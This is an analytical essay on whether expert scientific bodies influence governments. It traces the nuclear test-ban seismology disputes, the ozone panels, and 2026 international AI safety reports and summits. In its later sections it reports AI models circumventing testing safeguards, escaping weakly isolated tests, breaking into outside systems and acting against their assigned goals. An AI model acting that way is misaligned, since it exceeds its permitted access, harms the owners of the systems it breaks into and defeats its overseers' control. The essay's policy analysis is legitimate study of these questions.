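The experts met from 1 July to 21 August. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans, using sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion gives off only seismic waves, and so does an earthquake. The one accepted way to tell them apart was "first motion". An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station first moves up, whereas after an earthquake it first moves down at some of them. At least five stations had to receive a signal clear enough to show which way the ground first moved.

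The number of stations needed depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify. American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, which has the force of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 and suggested using existing earthquake stations as well. Western delegates replied that anyone could make an explosion look like an earthquake on the seismic record by swapping a few wires.

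The conference adopted a compromise suggested by William Penney, who led the British delegation. It called for 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, and about ten ships. The system would identify 90% or more of underground events equivalent to at least five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It would also detect one-kiloton explosions, but could distinguish only a few of them from earthquakes.

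The experts expected 20 to 100 events a year that instruments could not identify, even above five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the site of each one and might have to search 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted one for every unidentified event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

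Scoville was struck by how much the Soviets conceded. They accepted the principle of inspection, 15 to 20 posts on their territory, and flights over it with foreign observers aboard. Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow planned to test in secret during a ban, but the Western representatives he spoke to had changed their minds. The physicist Edward Teller, the best-known American opponent of a ban, thought the experts had neglected deliberate cheating, and he and other critics called the conference a Soviet propaganda victory.

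The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower responded to the experts' report by proposing that treaty talks begin on 31 October and offering to stop testing for a year. The three nuclear powers then largely stopped testing until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. This is good evidence for the hopeful view, although the experts were not the only cause. The Soviet Union had announced in March that it would stop testing if the others did, and Washington was under pressure to respond.

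### How new data undid the agreement

The experts had records from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more in the Hardtack II series. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, officials learned that December that the new tests' seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as expected from Rainier and that the first motion was harder to read. American seismologists concluded that the experts' statements about five kilotons would "apply more nearly to about 20 KT".

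In January 1959, American diplomats told their Soviet counterparts that underground nuclear explosions produced weaker seismic signals than previously thought. This made them harder to identify, because weaker signals resemble those of smaller earthquakes, which are far more common. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, rather than the earlier estimate of 20 to 100. At about the same time, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. In the worst case, a 300-kiloton explosion would produce the same signal as a one-kiloton explosion.

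An American panel proposed remedies within weeks. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* suggests using about 100 instruments at each post instead of ten, and placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. This would have put many more stations on Soviet soil.

Seismologists from both sides met again in November 1959, and Barth found from the verbatim records that they disagreed about almost everything. The Soviets said the Americans had used the wrong type of seismograph. They also wanted to discard readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans insisted on using every reading.

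These choices led to two formulas for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons, giving magnitudes of about 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2, and the difference mattered because many earthquakes fall between those magnitudes. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviets eventually said 3,000. In 1958 the two sides had agreed on 10,000.

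Both delegations insisted that they were following the evidence. Robert Gilpin, a political commentator writing in 1962, blamed the Soviets for specious arguments and contrived technicalities. Barth, however, finds no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists did not believe what they said, and the Americans had no instructions to look for disagreement. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a ban, joined Latter, who opposed one, in defending the theory of muffled explosions. But every scientist took his own country's position. Barth argues that the data were uncertain enough to permit either reading, and that the Soviets wanted to save an agreement while the Americans distrusted the Soviets.

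The 1958 estimate was closer to the truth than the American revision. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists had found they could distinguish almost all earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China from five-kiloton explosions. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 a year would be indistinguishable. If the formula that seismologists later derived for the main Soviet test site is comparable with the 1959 ones, a one-kiloton explosion there has a magnitude of 4.45, higher than even the Soviets had claimed. The network of 170 posts would have performed far better than its designers expected.

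Nobody could have known this in 1959, and the Americans were right to report data that contradicted an agreed finding. But the two sides had not agreed how to revise the finding. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding, since the treaty talks rested on it, and dismissed the new data as "views".

### What the test ban talks owed to science

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Barth attributes the gap to the disagreement over detection. Richards and Zavales agree that doubts about seismology "helped strongly" to prevent a complete ban, but they also describe obstacles that better seismology would not have removed. In early 1963 President John F. Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would accept two or three. The Soviets objected that inspectors would spy. Kennedy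 also lacked enough support in the Senate.

Other events had made the two governments more willing to sign an agreement. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both. Radioactivity from fallout had risen worldwide, and American strategists had less use for very large warheads, which had to be tested in the atmosphere.

The years after 1963 are better evidence for the sceptics. American spending on seismology had risen more than thirtyfold, largely because of the dispute, and by the late 1960s monitoring met the standard Washington had demanded in 1963. But no complete ban followed for almost thirty years, and six countries conducted more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early talks failed. If doubts about detection had been the main obstacle, governments would probably have returned to the ban once scientists had removed those doubts.

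### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996

After another expert meeting in Geneva in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a result. *The GSE Story* (2025), by the Italian seismologist Rodolfo Console, describes what followed. In July 1976 the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the main forum for arms-control talks, created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. Its first mandate ended in 1978, and later ones kept it going until 1996. The experts had to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, a way of sending the data, and centres to process it, but they did not have to decide whether a test ban was wise or how much undetected cheating a government should tolerate.

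Governments sent their own experts. The Soviet Union missed the first session but joined within a year, and China had an expert there by 1986. A Swede always chaired the group, and Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary throughout.

The experts spent much of their time building and testing a system for exchanging seismic data. Analysts at each station measured the arrival time and strength of every signal and sent the figures by telex through the world's weather services. By the second large trial, in 1991, stations were also sending full recordings by satellite. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington, analysed the data. A Soviet seismologist who doubted an American result could therefore check it on a computer in Moscow.

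For a long time governments did little with this work. Sweden's ambassador told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in 1978 that the group's first report was "a most valuable contribution", but treaty negotiations did not begin until 1994. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, in 1990, and the Cold War was over. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismic institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who worked there, says diplomats then used a "window of political opportunity" and drew heavily on the group's results. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty's seismic network has 170 stations, the same number as the largest version of Penney's plan.

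Members of the group wrote these histories and might be expected to emphasise its influence, yet even they attribute the timing to politics. Their modest claim is easy to believe, because diplomats would have struggled to design a global network from scratch in two years, and scientists from the rival countries had already tested one.

The treaty also avoids one cause of the 1959 quarrel, because scientists from rival countries do not have to agree on an accusation. The international staff collect and process the data, and each member state decides for itself whether a suspicious event was a violation.

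The treaty is still not in force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. The network operates anyway, and it detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Ringdal and colleagues also credit the treaty with establishing an international norm against testing.

### The ozone panels

Scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of useful industrial chemicals, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The dispute was over how much damage CFCs did and whether it justified the cost of replacing them. In 1985, scientists claimed that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared each year and that ozone was also declining worldwide.

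Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in 1987, before scientists had settled either claim. Richard Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the treaty imposed substantial costs to prevent "speculative future dangers". Governments had scientific advice, including an international assessment that the World Meteorological Organization published in 1986, but not proof.

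Findings had a clearer effect on what followed the Protocol. Edward Parson's chapter *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* describes how scientists largely resolved the two claims within a year, and how calls to eliminate CFCs completely spread as a result. Governments had expected to revise the treaty. Under Article 6, as quoted by NOAA (1998), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, the parties "shall convene appropriate panels of experts" and assess their controls using the available information.

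The UN Environment Programme began setting up four panels in 1988, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, according to UNEP's *Assessment Panels*. Member governments approved the panels and their terms of reference the next year. Ministers could therefore learn from the same process how bad the damage was and whether industry had a workable substitute, which probably made deeper cuts easier to agree on. Governments have strengthened the treaty several times since, most recently with a 2016 amendment, and the main ozone-depleting chemicals are in decline, according to AAAS's *The Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion and Its Impacts on Environmental Policy* (2017).

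People disagree about how much credit the panels deserve for this success. UNEP, which set them up, calls them "the pillars of the ozone protection regime". Barrett and Dannenberg, the economists who ran the threshold experiments, emphasise the trade restrictions that made it costly to stay out. The explanations are compatible, since the panels could show governments how far to cut while the trade rules gave them a reason to join. Neither applies easily to an arms race. CFCs did not make a country militarily stronger, so a government that gave them up had much less to fear from one that cheated.

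### Conditions that recur

Four conditions recur in the cases where governments used a joint finding. The table also lists a fifth, a way to revise the finding. Not having one caused much of the damage in 1959.

| Condition | 1958 conference | Group of Scientific Experts | Ozone panels | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow, measurable question | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
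| Data both sides can check | Very little | Yes | Yes | Little | Little |
| Experts trusted by their own governments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| A negotiation waiting for the answer | Yes | Only from 1994 | Yes | No | Partly |
| An agreed way to revise the finding | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The 1958 experts worked out the smallest secret nuclear test that instruments could identify, not how dangerous the tests were. From this, each government learned how much testing its rival could hide. A finding of this kind helps with a commitment problem, but most of what the AI bodies publish does not, because each body surveys a whole field. A similarly narrow question about AI would be how large a training run a country could hide from outside monitors.

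Asking experts a narrow question does not keep politics out. Richards and Zavales point out that technical experts who estimate what a system can detect soon end up judging whether that is good enough, which is a political decision. Climate negotiators have had IPCC assessments since 1990 and still argue over who should cut emissions, a question no measurement can settle.

Seismic waves from a nuclear test in Nevada or Kazakhstan reach other countries whether or not the tester wants them to, but little about an AI model reaches outsiders in this way. Chinese officials, for example, cannot repeat a British institute's test of an unreleased American model. Access to data is the condition that the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel are furthest from meeting, and neither can fix this without help from governments or companies.

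Sharing data also doesn't guarantee agreement. In 1959 the two delegations reached opposite conclusions from the same Nevada readings, which were too few to rule out either one. Many findings about AI today would have the same limitation.

Washington and Moscow could rely on the 1958 experts because the two governments had chosen them. This also made it easier for each delegation to defend its government's position in 1959. UN Panel members serve in a personal capacity, which protects their independence but gives no government a reason to regard them as its own. China voted for them and nominated an adviser to the 2026 Safety Report, while the United States did neither.

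The Group of Scientific Experts was better suited to rivals. Governments sent people they trusted, but neutral Sweden provided the chair, and the experts mostly had to make equipment work together. It is easier to settle whether a station's data had arrived than whether the other side could cheat.

In 1958 the test-ban talks began ten weeks after the experts finished. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for almost eighteen years before anyone needed its results, so scientists can usefully prepare for a negotiation that has not begun. The UN Panel reports to the Global Dialogue, which makes no rules. The United States and China are negotiating and still have to settle which AI incidents to report and how to grade them. Those questions are narrow enough for a joint technical group, but the two governments do not appear to have set one up.

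The AI bodies can revise their findings more easily, since both can publish new ones between full reports. Frequent updates would have helped in 1959 only if both governments had agreed in advance to accept them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to review their controls in light of new evidence, but no government has made that promise about AI.

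## What governments have done with the AI reports so far

Without a promise like that, a minister can quote a report approvingly and still do what the ministry had already planned. Citations are therefore weak evidence that a report changed what a government did. Outsiders can rarely see directly whether a government acted because of a finding, but they can check whether the finding came before the decision, whether something else explains the decision equally well, and what reasons officials gave.

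### The summits in Paris and Delhi

Bengio and his colleagues published the first full edition of the Safety Report less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration there in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI. Britain and the United States declined, although Britain had commissioned the Safety Report and an American official had sat on its Expert Advisory Panel. British officials complained that the declaration was too vague about global governance and avoided hard questions about national security. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. Neither objection concerned the report's scientific findings.

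By the Delhi summit a year later, the United States had also declined to back the second edition, and the General Assembly had just appointed the UN Panel. After going to Delhi, Guterres told the new members at their first meeting that he had found "real excitement about the Panel" among leaders in India (United Nations transcript, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The members had not yet written anything, so the leaders were welcoming the idea of a panel.

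### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Guterres also told the members that their first report would be "a reference point" for the Global Dialogue. Delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations came to Geneva for the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a debate on AI. The UN Panel's co-chairs therefore reached far more governments than the 30 or so that have nominated advisers to the Safety Report.

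The UN Panel published its report on 1 July, only five days before the meeting. By then the organisers had spent six months consulting governments, companies and campaigners, and had received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first.

The two diplomats who chaired the Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote the summary themselves, so no government had to sign it or refuse to. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

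- AI holds great promise, but countries need the capacity to use and govern it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

The Panel's members had written about all of these subjects, but none of the four areas mentions the Panel or its findings. They also leave out the members' less comfortable conclusions, that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill and that nobody can guarantee an agent will follow instructions. The four areas look much more like the ranking governments made in the consultations, before they could read the report.

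Speakers in Geneva did mention the Panel. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told reporters that its co-chair had said that "intelligence always comes with power", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. She was quoting a general remark rather than a scientific finding. Roberto Viola, speaking for the European Union, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The Panel's members had used the same phrase about competition in AI, but politicians were using it long before 2026, so the shared wording does not prove that he took it from the Panel.

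Guterres used the meeting to propose a child safety pledge for AI and to urge that all data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The Panel had just reported on manipulated images of children and on AI's growing use of energy, but Guterres had first called for the renewable energy target a year earlier, before the report.

Participants at a workshop two weeks later were more generous, according to Brookings. Some said the Panel's report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract. The workshop's rules barred attributing remarks, so it is impossible to know whether any government official held the favourable view.

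### The call of 21 September

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, counted 135 countries whose leaders mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. On 16 September, Guterres named the Panel as a source of evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

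Five days later, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region had access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds.

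The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The text stayed open for signature, and Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November.

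The leaders wrote that they were acting because AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and because leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace control. They mentioned neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb were responding to concerns that people from AI companies had raised, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He compared their proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

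The leaders probably had Bengio in mind, among other scientists, since he has warned about loss of control for years. If so, he influenced them as a prominent individual, and he might have done so even if he had not chaired the International AI Safety Report.

Guterres welcomed the governments' call and the Panel's brief on loss of control in a single statement, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). But the governments had agreed on the text of their call before the brief came out.

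The signatories did not define the thresholds at which states should meet, and no government could apply that part of the proposal until someone did. A scientific panel could at least report which measures of capability are reliable enough to use.

### The scientists' letter

On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of serious security incidents, which would eventually be public. The scientists wanted developers to start by cutting such models off from outside networks, under independent oversight. Six technology companies had already signed a voluntary White House accord, but the scientists thought voluntary commitments were not enough. The letter also followed several cases in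 which models had escaped weakly isolated tests and broken into outside systems. These details are from *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

A few days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology policy at the European Commission, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with risks from rogue AI systems.

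Bengio's signature makes it harder to keep science and advocacy apart. In July he said that policy recommendations would politicise the UN Panel's work, but three months later he recommended a new international body. He signed as an individual, and panel members are entitled to their own opinions. Still, an American official who already suspected the Panel of leading to global regulation could now quote its co-chair calling for it.

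### The Paris Call

Macron brought together about 50 people on 9 November, some in Paris and some by video. They included leaders from Canada, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, the American treasury secretary, Bengio, and executives of seven companies, among them Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call, which the French presidency described as the first in which companies committed to an international response on advanced models.

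Its signatories went into more detail than those of the September call. Developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build in ways of stopping them. Governments planned secure channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

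If the companies keep that last promise, they will fill one of the gaps the two panels have complained about. That would help the panels' reports more than the reports appear to have influenced the Paris Call. However, the French communiqué set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and each developer could still decide that an awkward result was sensitive.

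Macron's explanation was similar to the one in the September call. In a post in French that day, he wrote that the rapid progress of AI brings real risks to collective security and that "we have already seen it." NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces the post, which does not mention any report.

### The Bridgetown summit

Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In an interview with Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill said the reason was rising concern over "some of these incidents where AI models have hacked into websites" and acted against the goals people had given them.

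The organisers did not plan a negotiated outcome and excluded military uses. They expected a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts and members of the UN Panel to attend. One round table covered risk management, and the other covered access, inclusion and languages.

At the conference, Guterres called on states to "develop within the next year a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Speaking to reporters at the close, he called on them "to begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX, which would be much easier. Member states took eleven months to settle just the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue, so completing a framework by November 2027 would be fast for the UN.

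Gill said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own arrangements with some common features, such as a shared understanding of emerging risks, comparable evaluations, agreed terms and a way to learn from serious incidents and near misses. The two panels already work on shared understanding and agreed terms, but they can do less about comparable evaluations, which need laboratories, and incident reports, which need developers' cooperation.

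According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, the hosts' closing statement was a political appeal with no firm funding, and there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres hoped for about $3 billion in initial pledges to a fund that would help poorer countries build AI capacity, but the statement named no donors. He leaves office at the end of December and, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi“*, will advise his successor to pay particular attention to control of AI.

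Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs a switch to turn off the AI systems it buys, as a condition of purchase. No panel can decide either question for her, but its members could tell her whether such a switch would work on a capable agent, which a government would need to know before writing it into a contract.

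The UN Panel had its clearest role of the year at Bridgetown, where a finding closely matched a political request. A paper by its members stressed the value of testing AI in local languages, and one of them, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, said models did much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. In his opening remarks, Guterres had asked for countries to become better able to test AI in their own contexts, according to WAM (2026). But poorer countries had been asking for this kind of help since before the Panel existed. To show the need, Gill cited the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

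### Incidents or reports?

| Initiative | Supporters | What its organisers or signatories pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission at first; 32 states and the Commission by 20 November | Recent break-ins by AI systems; warnings from scientists and companies |
| Scientists' letter, 13 October | About 400 scientists | Weaknesses in how developers test and contain models |
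| Paris Call, 9 November | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders by 23 November, according to Macron | Risks already visible |
| Bridgetown call, 23 November | Guterres and Mottley | Models that hacked websites |

Støre, Macron and Gill all explained publicly why they acted, and none of them credited a report. Guterres, who has praised the Panel more than anyone, spoke in his opening remarks in Bridgetown about outages, cyberattacks and warnings from developers. The summer's security incidents explain the governments' actions better than the reports do. The Safety Report's second edition had been available since February and the UN Panel's report since early July, but governments began signing declarations only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

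Some of the ideas were older than the incidents, though. At Évian in June, before the UN Panel had published anything, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had already discussed sharing information about AI incidents. The Panel's September brief argued for pooling this information, which may have strengthened the case for it in November.

The scientists may also have affected how officials understood the incidents. LeCun blamed badly designed tests, which would call for better engineering at a few companies. Gill told Goldberg that the models had "displayed intent" and acted against their assigned goals. That is close to the brief's account of misalignment and gives a stronger reason for international action. But Gill's office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so his agreement does not show that national governments have accepted the diagnosis. The September signatories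 described what the systems had done but did not explain why.

The reports may have helped in a way that the dates don't rule out. Ministers who had read in February that models were exploiting loopholes in their tests might have taken the July break-in more seriously than they otherwise would have. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without a minister's memoirs or a ministry's internal papers, which rarely become public within a year.

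### Traces in national law

The most specific evidence of governments using the reports comes from California. The state's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents in four categories of risk. Participants in the Brookings workshop said these provisions drew on California's own expert report on frontier AI and on the Safety Report. California's definition of an incident matters because many leading American developers have their headquarters there. New York has coordinated with California on the definition, so an idea from an international assessment may reach a second state.

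Participants also said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and are shaping how risks are tracked there. If that is right, American and Chinese regulators already share some terms for classifying incidents, taken from a report that the American government declined to back in 2026.

Both claims are second-hand, and the participants were anonymous. The claim about China is weaker because the three categories are broad enough that Chinese drafters could have arrived at something similar themselves. A government can also borrow a classification without accepting any judgement about how likely or serious the risks are. The claim about California is easier to believe because it concerns particular provisions, but the state's own experts probably influenced its legislators more than an international report did.

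The Safety Report may also influence governments through the people who work on it, without being cited. Most of its Secretariat works in Britain's AI Security Institute, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise at Macron's meeting. He also plans to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Staff who spend months sorting the evidence on AI risk presumably use some of it in their other work, but a British decision that benefited from this would appear to be based on the institute's own advice.

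Daystar University in Kenya hosted a presentation of the 2026 edition of the Safety Report. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard summarised it at length but reported no government decision that followed from the presentation. A Kenyan official had a seat on the Expert Advisory Panel in 2025. Kenya's president, William Ruto, signed the September call, but its text gives reasons other than the Safety Report.
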